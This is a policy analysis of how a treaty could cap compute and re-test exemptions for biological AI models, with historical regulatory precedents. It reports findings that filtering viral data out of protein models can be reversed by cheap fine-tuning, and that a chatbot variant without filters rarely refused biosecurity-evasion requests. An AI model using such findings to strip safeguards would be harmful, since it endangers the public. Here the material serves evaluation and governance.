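In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast the first effect by assuming that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models in roughly the same way.

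| Limit | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103–306 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45–148 | 81 |

The forecast draws on a database of notable models, so the true numbers could be higher. It also assumes that no ban interrupts the trend. But it shows how quickly a rule meant for a few laboratories can come to cover many more and require more inspectors.

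Training compute is growing more slowly for biological models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 (range 2.0 to 6.0), and that of more specialised protein models about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 (range 1.1 to 7.4). Both estimates are uncertain, and growth was faster before those dates. If the compute used for the largest biological models, now about 10^24 FLOP, grew 3.7-fold a year, it would reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 21 months. At 2.2-fold a year, it would take nearly three years.

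The second effect is algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues expect it to make models at the MIRI draft's upper limit more capable, potentially much more, even before the treaty takes effect. They cite a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year, so a limit of C FLOP does the work of C × 3^t after t years:

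10^22 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^22

After two years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^22 FLOP at the start. After a little more than four years, the gain would be a hundredfold. Runs small enough to need no approval under the MIRI draft could then produce models as capable as those its upper limit was meant to prevent. The draft's restrictions on research might slow these gains.

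The rate is uncertain even for language models. Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, estimated that each halving takes about 5 to 14 months, so two years of progress could make each FLOP as little as 3 or as much as 28 times as effective.

The same rate may not hold in biology, where the available comparisons give different results. The small ESM3 model in the scaling study scored 0.76 at predicting which amino acids touch, about the same as the 0.75 scored by an ESM2 model with 3 billion parameters. The ESM3 model used 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and the ESM2 model, released about two years earlier, used 1.8 × 10^22. That is a 27-fold reduction, or about fivefold a year. Part of the reduction may come from ESM3's training on structures predicted by other models, because its total excludes the compute used to make those predictions.

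The newer ESMC models suggest much less progress per FLOP. The 600-million-parameter version rivals the same ESM2 model with a fifth of the parameters, but it took slightly more compute to train, at 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Biohub had trained a small model for longer so that people could run it cheaply. Between the two models, a parameter cap would have become looser, while a compute cap would have stayed about as strict.

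### The limits on supercomputer exports

The United States has already had to update a computing limit as it became outdated. During and after the Cold War, it required licences to export fast computers, measuring their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s, a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration raised this to 1,500 in 1994, then introduced different limits for different groups of countries. For civilian buyers in a group that included China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS from 1996. The administration announced an increase to 12,300 in 1999, and by January 2001 the limit was 85,000.

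Progress in ordinary computers forced these changes. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop machine as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. Officials could not sensibly require export licenses for products that shops were selling by the thousand. Congress made it harder to keep the limits current by requiring 180 days' notice before certain new ones took effect. It later cut the notice period to 60 days.

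The increases kept the system workable, but fast computers had not become safe. A calculation that helps design a weapon needs the same number of operations however common the computer is. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the controls ineffective, partly because buyers could link many cheaper machines together.

Export limits on supercomputers applied to the speed of one machine, whereas a scale cap applies to the total computation behind a model, so developers could not avoid it by linking machines. But there would be similar pressure to raise the cap, because as more laboratories reached it, they would argue that it had become unrealistic. Raising the cap would be riskier than raising the supercomputer limits was, because algorithmic progress would already have allowed more capable models within the same cap.

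### Ways to update the number

A scheduled reduction would lower the cap by law each year to match expected progress in language models. If drafters accepted the threefold estimate, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. Laboratories could plan for each step, and a deadlocked committee could not prevent it. But by the third year the cap would be too low to permit a new biology model as large as xTrimoPGLM-100B or the largest ESM3, even if such models had not gained any general ability.

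Indexing the cap to test results ties it to measured progress. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest adjusting a limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would use a broad set of capability tests and keep a large safety margin, because such tests are still imprecise. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 took a simpler approach, covering any model expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill instead used a fixed number that an agency could revise from 2027.

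The choice of test can determine whether officials lower a cap. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^23 if officials had indexed it to the comparison between ESM2 and the small ESM3 model. The comparison with ESMC would have given them no reason to lower it. A benchmark also stops being useful once most models do well on it, and a company that finds a more efficient method may keep it secret.

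A high cap on scientific models exists mainly to stop general systems from passing as scientific ones, so general-purpose tests are the right basis for adjusting it. Drafters can avoid tightening the limit on biology models by setting a separate limit on training with general text and computer code, and adjusting only that one. A model trained on protein sequences alone would keep its full compute allowance unless tests showed that such models were acquiring general abilities.

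Another option is to index the limit to the largest current models. Erben and colleagues recommend aiming EU thresholds at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a limit set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A steady number helps an agency with a fixed number of staff, but indexing is unsuitable for an exemption from a ban because the permitted size would rise whenever the largest models grew.

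None of these methods responds quickly to a surprise, such as a new training method that cuts the required compute tenfold in a month. For such cases, a treaty needs something like the MIRI draft's emergency power to change the thresholds immediately. The EU's procedure is slower, but it lets the Commission amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, without a full legislative vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel also meet regularly to revise the limits.

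Emergency power should be used mainly to lower the cap, because lowering it by mistake delays some projects, while raising it by mistake may lead developers to publish models that nobody can recall. The technical body could therefore lower the cap immediately on evidence of faster progress, but would need published test results and a vote to raise it. The supercomputer limits did not treat increases and decreases differently in this way, and throughout the 1990s the pressure to raise them came from manufacturers whose products had exceeded them.

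## What a capability re-test has to measure

Whoever reassesses a model has to decide what result would end the exemption, then run the model. The table lists the steps in order for a biological model.

| Step | What the examiner does | Example for a protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | States which outcome the test should help prevent | Making a virus more dangerous to people |
| Choose proxy tasks | Picks safe tasks that need the same skill | Ranking mutations that laboratories have already measured |
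| Set the failing score | Publishes it before anyone runs the model | A stated margin above an existing public model |
| Test two versions | Runs the model as released and after realistic changes | The downloadable model, then a copy with further training |
| Compare | Runs tools that anyone can already get on the same tasks | The best open protein models of that year |
| Report uncertainty | Gives a range for each score and an estimate of missed detections | The spread across viruses and experiments |

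### The harm and the stand-in

A capability re-test should start from the harm it is meant to detect, because what a biological model produces can be new without being dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that an unfamiliar sequence is not by itself evidence of a pathogen. An agent capable of mass harm would probably need several other traits, such as the ability to spread between hosts. The review therefore recommends that evaluations focus on capabilities linked to large-scale harm. A test that treated every novel protein as a warning would fail almost every design model, including those that help develop vaccines. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, likewise want evaluators to identify the most worrying capabilities before they design tests.

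Examiners cannot safely test the harm itself, so they need a stand-in. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests of a language model on work related to harmful agents or "intentional proxies of those agents". For a protein model, one convenient stand-in is the mutation-ranking test described earlier, which uses existing laboratory results, so nobody has to make anything new.

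### Why tests for chatbots do not fit

Most existing tests of biological risk are for language models. SecureBio uses tests in which the model either selects all the correct answers from a list or writes an answer that examiners mark against a rubric. The questions range from general biology to practical troubleshooting. *BioTIER* (2026) instead uses 542 prompts to check whether a chatbot refuses hazardous requests and still answers harmless ones.

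Tests that measure how well a model answers virology questions, or whether it refuses them, do not work on a model such as ESM2, which can do neither. If an examiner recorded this as a score of zero, the score would not be evidence about the model's skill with viral proteins.

Scoring the outputs is also harder, because an examiner can check a written answer against a key, but often nobody knows whether a newly generated protein works until a laboratory makes it. Making a hazardous protein for a test would create the risk that the test is meant to assess. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2025), in a review of protein language models, treat the evaluation of biological outputs as a separate problem. In practice, examiners can measure how well a model predicts known sequences, how closely its scores match past experiments, and how much useful information they can extract from its internal representations.

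Some newer tests cover AI agents that use biological software. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives agents biological tasks, and the ABLE benchmark tests whether language models can operate protein design tools. These tests suit an exempted model that people will mostly use through an agent. Experts at a 2025 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), said that biological capability often emerges from connected systems, and that tests should resemble how people actually use the models. A re-test could therefore include a run with a current agent operating the exempted model. That run might show greater risk than the previous one even if the model hadn't changed, because agents had improved.

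### What remained in Evo 2 after data filtering

BioRiskEval is the fullest published test for models that output sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, one of the models described earlier that were trained on filtered data.

| What BioRiskEval tests | Data | Measure |
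|---|---|---|
| Predicting viral sequences | About 10.2 million sequences of viruses found in people | Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better |
| Ranking mutations | 156,178 variants from 16 experiments on human viruses | Spearman correlation |
| Predicting virulence | 369 measurements of how lethal influenza A strains were in mice | Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks |

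With the usual scoring method, Evo 2 was almost useless at ranking mutations in human viruses, with an average correlation of 0.034. A regulator who relied on that result would have concluded that the training-data filter had worked. Wei and colleagues then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from the numbers inside the network, to a small set of measured mutations and tested it on the rest. Without any change to Evo 2's parameters, the correlation reached 0.159, about the same as an ESM2 model whose training data had included viruses. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.46 on virulence.

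Wei and colleagues conclude that relevant knowledge survived the filter, but their control experiment suggests that much of Evo 2's score came from another source. They fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 beat it by 52.8% on mutations and 77% on virulence, so Llama must have scored about 0.10 and 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's score in each case. The measured examples, or simple regularities in the sequences, probably account for that part. The comparison with ESM2 also favours Evo 2, because ESM2 received no measured examples.

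Evo 2's lead over Llama still suggests that filtering did not remove all the useful information. For a regulator who wants to know what users could do, the score matters more than where it came from.

Further training on viral data recovered much of the missing ability, raising the mutation score from 0.034 to 0.164. Sequence prediction also improved for close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but much less for distant ones. A filter that leaves out one species but keeps its close relatives may therefore offer little protection.

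The virulence test also showed that a proxy can be misleading. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on influenza sequences, its perplexity fell sharply, but its best virulence score, a more direct measure of hazard, rose by only 5%. An examiner who measured only perplexity would have reported a large increase in hazard.

None of these scores is high. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call the abilities they found too modest and unreliable to weaponise easily. The virulence data cover only influenza A, and Evo 2 was the only filtered model in the study. BioRiskEval does not test whether a model can design viral proteins or predict which hosts a virus can infect.

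### The AISI study of filtered protein models

Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so they could not measure exactly what filtering had removed. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of otherwise identical models, each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The next table shows how much filtering out all proteins labelled as viral changed the results for the two largest model sizes.

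| Task | Model size | Change on viral proteins | Change on other proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations (Spearman correlation) | 650 million | −0.068 | Almost none |
| Ranking mutations (Spearman correlation) | 3 billion | −0.124 | Almost none |
| Predicting which distant amino acids touch | 650 million | −1.70 percentage points | +0.73 points |
| Predicting which distant amino acids touch | 3 billion | −2.80 percentage points | +0.60 points |

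Filtering the data did not significantly reduce the ability to rank viral mutations in models below 650 million parameters. These smaller models had less of that ability to begin with, so filtering the data for a very small model may add little safety on this measure.

When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the proteins that had been left out, the models regained almost all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time and under half a percent of the compute used for its original training. The dollar figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data are public. AISI describes the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

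Restoring the abilities lost to filtering took more resources as model size increased, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They trained their models for fewer steps than the original ESM2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have increased it. However, they tested only one way of restoring the lost abilities and warn that less demanding ones may exist.

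Filtering appears to hold up better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered text models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject, much more than it takes to undo safeguards added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in that study would still cost under $100 in computing, if a suitable dataset were available.

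### Testing the model that users will have

Testing a model before users train it further can understate the capabilities they will have, even if none of them wants to remove a safeguard. Suppose an authority had set a failing score of 0.20 for ranking viral mutations. A filtered 3-billion-parameter model in the AISI study scored 0.141 and would have passed. Maiwald and colleagues then trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allows, and its score on viral proteins rose to 0.214, high enough to fail. A laboratory could make the same kind of change while improving the model for ordinary research.

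The filter still had some value, since an unfiltered model given the same extra training scored 0.091 higher. But the exemption would have been based on a result that no longer described the model in use.

Examiners also need to test a modified version of the model, and the rules should specify how much effort that test requires. They could set a budget of chip time, staff time and data that matches what a plausible user could obtain. Without a set budget, two competent teams could reach opposite results, and the developer could dispute whichever it disliked.

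OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company measured the models' ability in biology before and after maximising it, then compared the results with those of models already available. Across four outside evaluations, gpt-oss performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 and better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

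The modifications a re-test should try depend on how people will access the model. Users can retrain a model if the developer publishes its weights, but if they can reach it only through the developer's servers, they can change only what the developer allows, though safeguards can still fail.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why several configurations need testing. OpenAI's model, with all the safeguards of the public product, refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. An early variant without the separate filters around the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without those filters. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would not have found the weakness.

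### Setting the failing score

The authority should publish the failing score before the test, because a result close to the threshold is easy to dispute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols. Anthropic had named a twofold improvement as its warning signal in advance. Claude Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold improvement and Opus 4.5 a 1.97-fold one, and Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true improvement from Opus 4.5 was below twofold or whether the later decline was real.

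Ideally, an authority would derive the score from expected harm. Anterola and colleagues start from a simple formula:

risk = number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

A biological attack succeeds only if each of its stages succeeds, so its probability of success is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each term is the probability that one stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did. For cyberattacks, researchers can correct their estimates against records of real incidents. There have been effectively no successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so every term rests on expert judgement that nobody can check against outcomes.

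Anterola and colleagues conclude that no defensible biological threshold can be set yet. They found no test that covers every stage of an attack, still leaves models room to improve and has been validated by the research community. Several tests of written knowledge are already too easy for leading models. On a harder virology test, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts, so scoring above experts no longer distinguishes dangerous models from the rest.

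Even with good estimates, a rule has to specify whether its threshold applies to the relative or the absolute increase in risk, because a model could exceed one limit and comply with the other. Suppose an attack has three stages with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, which gives 0.0005 overall. A model that doubles the second probability doubles the overall probability to 0.001, but the absolute increase is only one in two thousand.

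Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. A model would cross it if simulations based on expert estimates showed, with high confidence, that the model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, and if that improvement came from the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill, which hold attackers back most. But a protein model mainly affects the design of the agent, so it could become much better at design without crossing such a threshold. Drafters therefore could not adopt the threshold unchanged for scientific models.

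For now, a comparison with public tools is easier to apply because the authority would not have to estimate casualties or attack rates. The model would fail if its modified version beat the best freely available tool on the proxy tasks by more than a fixed margin. The result would also show what the exemption adds to what people can already do.

A test that compares each new model with the best public one can become more lenient over time. If each model may be 5% better and then becomes public, ten rounds allow a 63% improvement (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). OpenAI's safety framework avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. An authority could require both comparisons and fail a model that exceeded either margin.

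The re-test would also have to define which tools count as "available". In the ReproBAIT study, agents matched a closed-source tool on one of its functions, which suggests that people without access to some private tools may be able to reproduce what they do. Counting such tools as available would raise the baseline and make the test easier to pass. A cautious authority would therefore count only tools that anyone can download or use.

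### How often tests miss

Every test misses some dangerous models. Suppose one detects a dangerous model 70% of the time, so it misses 30%. If an authority runs three tests with independent errors and acts on any one failure, the chance that all three miss is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Repeating the same flawed test may not help. If the test misses a model because it leaves out the dangerous skill, it will miss that model every time, and the chance of a miss stays at 30%.

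Most tests probably fall between these extremes. Let s be the share of dangerous models that a test can never detect, and q the chance that one run misses a given model among the rest. The chance that n runs all miss a dangerous model is then s + (1 − s) × qⁿ. The table sets q for each value of s so that a single run misses 30% of dangerous models.

| Dangerous models the test can never detect | Missed by one run | Missed by three runs |
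|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 30.0% |

Repeating a test on a chatbot has some value, because in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) the same model sometimes responded differently to the same prompts on different days. A protein model's mutation score is a fixed calculation, so the same weights and data give the same result each time, and such a test belongs in the bottom row. More independent evidence has to come from different proxy tasks, different kinds of modification or a different team of examiners.

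The detection rate is itself uncertain. To estimate it, examiners need models they know have the capability, such as versions trained with the restricted data in a secure facility. If a test detected 14 of 20 such models, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Across that interval, between 0.2% and 16% of dangerous models could go undetected by all three independent tests.

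Scores based on few experiments can also mislead. For one virus family in the AISI study, filtering appeared to lower the correlation by 0.294. Only three experiments covered that family, and the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.614 to a rise of 0.025, so an examiner who reported only the average could have presented a chance result as a large effect.

Extra tests also produce more false alarms. Imagine 1,200 models, 20 of them dangerous, and tests that each wrongly fail 5% of harmless models. One test would find 14 of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 59 others. Three independent tests would find about 19 but wrongly fail about 168, so nine in ten failures would be mistakes. Broad, cheap tests are therefore best for choosing which models need a closer examination.

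### Who could test 1,200 models

Very few developers of biological models do any of this. Epoch AI counts a risk-related evaluation only if someone tested whether the model could perform a risky task, so a written analysis or a consultation with experts does not qualify. About 28 of the 1,196 models it reviewed (2.3%) met this definition, and only about nine of those were not frontier language models. Evo 2 is one of the few specialised models whose developers reported such tests. The true number may be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI relied mainly on published papers and a company may test a model without reporting it.

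The universities that develop most of these models are poorly placed to test them. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2024 that voluntary assessment would not be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard method. Developers testing their own models would also have a stake in the result.

Computing is a minor part of the cost. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, the further training that raised Evo 2's mutation score would cost about $116. Most of the 1,196 models are no larger than Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version, and at $100 each, similar training for all of them would cost around $120,000. That estimate covers one kind of modification on one set of tasks.

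Expert time is much scarcer. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, on 13 November. At that pace, one team would need about 59 years to test the models in the database one at a time. Tests of protein models could be more automated than tests of a leading chatbot, but the protein models vary widely in design, so examiners would have to adapt their software to many of them. Only about 23% of the models have open weights, and an authority would need the legal power to demand access to the rest.

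Most of the 1,196 do not need a full examination. Besides triggers based on data and compute like those discussed earlier, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended scrutiny for biological models whose developers claim worrying capabilities. A developer could avoid this last trigger by describing its model modestly. Expert screening like that done by RAND Europe and CLTR would help to catch such models. They rated 28 tools Red or Amber, and one team working at SecureBio's pace could examine that many in about 17 months.

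*BioTIER* describes the BRACE framework, whose motto is "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often". Automated benchmarks would screen models early, and experts would regularly try to draw out dangerous abilities. For exempted biological models, a government institute such as AISI could maintain the shared tests and accredit outside groups to run them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes building the capacity to quickly measure how much AI helps with risky biological tasks. One participant in its roundtable noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. An authority that waited for published studies would be relying on tests of models several years old.

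Accredited testers would also need to report their results in the same format. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that biological evaluations of general-purpose models are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps its users. An equivalent format for an exempted protein model would record the exact version tested, the modifications and their budget, the public tools used for comparison, and the failing score with the date the authority set it.

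## When the exemption expires and what happens then

A set date, a change in the model, or a change in the world around it can trigger a re-test. The clause also has to specify what happens to the exemption if the re-test is late or never takes place.

### Dates and triggering events

A fixed date is simple to enforce, because nobody has to notice a change and everyone can plan ahead. However, a developer may alter a model the week after it passes. An event trigger can prompt a reassessment sooner, but only if the authority hears about the event.

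| Event | Who usually knows first | How the authority could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer, or whoever fine-tunes an open model | Compute records and declarations |
| New training data | The same people | Declarations, and access logs if a secure facility holds the data |
| New connected tools | Often the users | Hosting records, or tests with current AI agents |
| A discovery about similar models | Researchers anywhere | Publications and reports from testing institutes |

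Developers control their own training and data, so they can report both in advance. But new tools and discoveries can change what people are able to do with a model even if its parameters stay the same, and its developer may not hear of them. Only a fixed expiry date reliably covers changes that nobody reports. A discovery can also affect many models at once. A worrying result for ESM2, for example, should lead to tests of the models built on it, probably starting with quick automated tests.

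Event triggers need a minimum size of change, or a laboratory that updates its model every week would never finish testing. The minimum should apply to the total change since the last test. If it applied to each update separately, a developer could make a large change in many small steps without triggering a new test.

Under Canada's pesticide law, regulators re-evaluate pesticides already on the market and hold an additional special review only in certain circumstances, according to Health Canada's *Proposed special review decision for methyl bromide and associated end-use products* (2024). Methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, went through both kinds of review. In June 2025 Health Canada cancelled its use on soil before planting, as Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reported. An exemption for a scientific model could likewise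 expire on a set date or after a triggering event, whichever came first.

### How much can change between tests

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that training compute for leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year. The paper relies on Epoch AI, which estimates growth for protein language models at 4.0-fold a year counting only the largest model at each date, and 2.7-fold counting the top ten.

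If methods also improve threefold a year, as they roughly have for language models, effective scale (compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor of between 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 3 = 12 each year. Over t years, it grows by a factor of 6^t to 12^t.

| Time between tests | Growth at the slower rate | Growth at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| One year | 6 times | 12 times |
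| Two years | 36 times | 144 times |
| Three years | 216 times | 1,728 times |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues schedules regular reviews only every three years. By the next review, an exemption for "medical technology" could cover models with hundreds of times the effective scale of those the officials had in mind.

Hazard depends on a model's data and design as well as its effective scale. The table gives a rough bound on how much scale and methods can change unseen, but it does not measure how much hazard grows.

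The bound may also be too high, because the largest known biological training runs have barely grown since ESM3 in 2024. If compute stopped growing altogether, better methods alone would produce a 27-fold increase over three years, or 1.7-fold over six months, assuming methods improve as fast in biology as they do for language models.

A scale cap lowers the bound further. If the largest models start at 10^24 FLOP and the cap is 10^25, compute can grow only tenfold. The maximum increase over three years is then 270-fold (10 × 27) instead of 1,728-fold. The cap does not reduce the factor of 27, which is the main reason to combine the cap with an expiry date.

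These figures describe the newest models in a field, so they matter most when an exemption covers an activity or a series of models. A finished model does not gain effective scale, though people may find better ways to use it. An authority could therefore test an unchanged model less often than one still in development, as long as it could test sooner if someone found a better way to use the model.

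### What happens if nobody decides

The exemption could lapse by default unless the authority renews it. Developers then have a strong reason to apply early and supply complete evidence, but a slow or underfunded authority could end a research programme without finding a problem. If the exemption continues until the authority decides, developers are protected from official delays, but they also gain from every month of delay.

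The burden of proof involves a similar choice. A rule can require the developer to supply the evidence without settling whether the exemption ends if that evidence is incomplete. The EU's rules on hazardous substances in electronics, known as RoHS, show how separate these two questions can be.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) restricts substances such as lead and mercury but exempts particular uses. An exemption lasts up to five years, or seven for medical devices and monitoring instruments. Companies must apply for renewal at least 18 months before the exemption expires, and the European Commission should normally decide at least six months before expiry. If the Commission is late, the exemption stays valid. If it refuses the renewal, the exemption ends 12 to 18 months later. An exemption ends on its original date only if nobody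 applies in time.

According to the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*, a decision currently takes 18 to 24 months. A company that applies at the deadline can therefore expect to keep its exemption at least until the expiry date, and often for months afterwards.

The exemption for lead in high-temperature solder lasted much longer than that. Its wording had not changed since 2003, and it was due to expire for most products in July 2021. Companies applied for renewal in January 2020, and consultants finished a technical study in February 2022. The European Commission renewed the exemption only in September 2025, according to its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 8.9.2025 amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025). At the growth rates above, the effective scale of leading biological models would increase more than a thousandfold during a delay that long.

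The study found that companies often relied on this exemption without a clear technical need. Experts from the member states complained that applicants had supplied too little information. The European Commission agreed that the burden of proof lies with the applicant and warned that it would have to consider refusing next time if data were still missing. It still renewed the exemption, dividing it into seven narrower uses that together covered everything the old one had, with shorter validity periods.

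Long delays are common under these rules. The European Commission received requests to renew an exemption for lead in glass and ceramics in 2019 and 2020, and published its decision in November 2025. In an earlier round, companies applied around the end of 2014 to renew exemptions due to expire in July 2016, and the last decision came in February 2019, according to Compliance & Risks' *RoHS Exemptions Webinar* (2022). The Commission renewed many of these exemptions with the same wording and narrowed a few.

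New expiry dates may not last long either. The November 2025 decisions took effect on 11 December. By 16 December, new renewal requests had overridden many of the dates, according to GreenSoft Technology, a compliance firm.

The Commission's own review in 2023 found that the rules on validity were too complex, the process was long and companies could not predict the outcome, according to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2023). Compliance & Risks reports that a reform, Directive (EU) 2025/2456, moves the technical assessment to the European Chemicals Agency from August 2027. CIRS Group's *EU Transfers Partial Scientific and Technical Tasks of RoHS to ECHA* lists the new deadlines: 45 days to check that an application is complete, 12 months for the agency's opinions and nine months for the Commission's decision. These add up to more than 22 months, but companies still have to apply only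 18 months before expiry. Even if officials met every deadline, a decision could come four months after the expiry date, and the old exemption would continue in the meantime.

For an AI exemption, a drafter can add up the delays. If a model becomes dangerous the day after a test, the longest it can remain exempt is:

time between tests + time to decide + transition period

With tests every three years and the longer EU figures, the total is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78 months, or six and a half years. With tests every six months, a one-month decision and a three-month transition, it is ten months. Testing more often achieves little if the decision and transition periods remain long.

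### Treaties under which exemptions lapse

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, uses the opposite default. A country's registration for an exemption ends five years after the rules for that chemical take effect, unless the conference of all member countries extends it by up to five more years. The convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* requires a country seeking an extension to justify its continuing need at least 12 months before the last conference that precedes the expiry date. The conferences are usually about two years apart, so a country may have to apply almost three years ahead. An AI developer's evidence submitted that early would be badly out of date by the time the exemption expired.

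Only South Korea has requested extensions, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. It wanted to keep using firefighting foams that contain two groups of restricted chemicals, and the conference gave it four more years, until 2 June 2030 in the Convention's record. Once no country is registered for an exemption, the treaty allows no new registrations for that use. In 2019 the conference noted that this had happened to the exemption for using lindane against head lice and scabies, according to the Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*.

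The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further by authorising a quantity of a banned chemical for one or more specified years. Its *Decision IV/25* lets a government nominate a use as essential if it is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and has no feasible alternative. For most chemicals, the government applies at least nine months before the annual meeting of member countries. A panel of experts makes a recommendation, and the meeting decides. If no government applies, no exemption exists, so nobody has to withdraw one.

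Asthma inhalers were the best-known essential use. Wealthier countries had to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1 January 1996, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but many inhalers still needed them. Parties to the Montreal Protocol routinely renewed the exemption for years, and still authorised CFCs for inhalers for 2014, 18 years after that date. EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers* reports that all the former essential uses in the United States have since moved to alternatives.

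One reason may be that the member countries attached conditions to later renewals. The Ozone Secretariat cites a decision that refused further CFCs to any wealthier country that missed the deadline for submitting a plan to phase out one common type of inhaler. A government therefore had to show that it still needed CFCs and how that need would end.

The treaty has a similar system of critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide, a fumigant that wealthier countries had to phase out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. To get an exemption, a government must show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, that no feasible alternative exists and that it is working on one. The expert panel can recommend all, part or none of the requested amount, and can ask for more information if it cannot assess the request.

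Requests for methyl bromide exemptions fell from 18,700 tonnes in more than 140 nominations for 2005 to less than 3 tonnes in a single nomination for 2025, according to *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The last applicant was Canada, for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. Member countries approved the same amount for this use, 5.261 tonnes, in nine of the ten years from 2011 to 2020. The protocol's *Decision XXXVI/8* approved 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and noted Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. Because the exemption expired annually, Canada had to defend the use in public each year, though member countries still repeated the approval for a decade.

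The treaty also permanently exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which allows a rare comparison with exemptions that expire. Countries still used about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, only around 20% less than a few years earlier, according to TEAP (2026). The lack of an expiry date is probably not the only reason. Importing countries often require these treatments, and New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 without any treaty deadline. But the permanent exemption also attracted a use that other countries had phased out. The United States alone classifies soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine use, and it reported up to 1,476 tonnes for it in 2009. If only some AI exemptions expire, developers will have the same reason to move their work into a category that doesn't.

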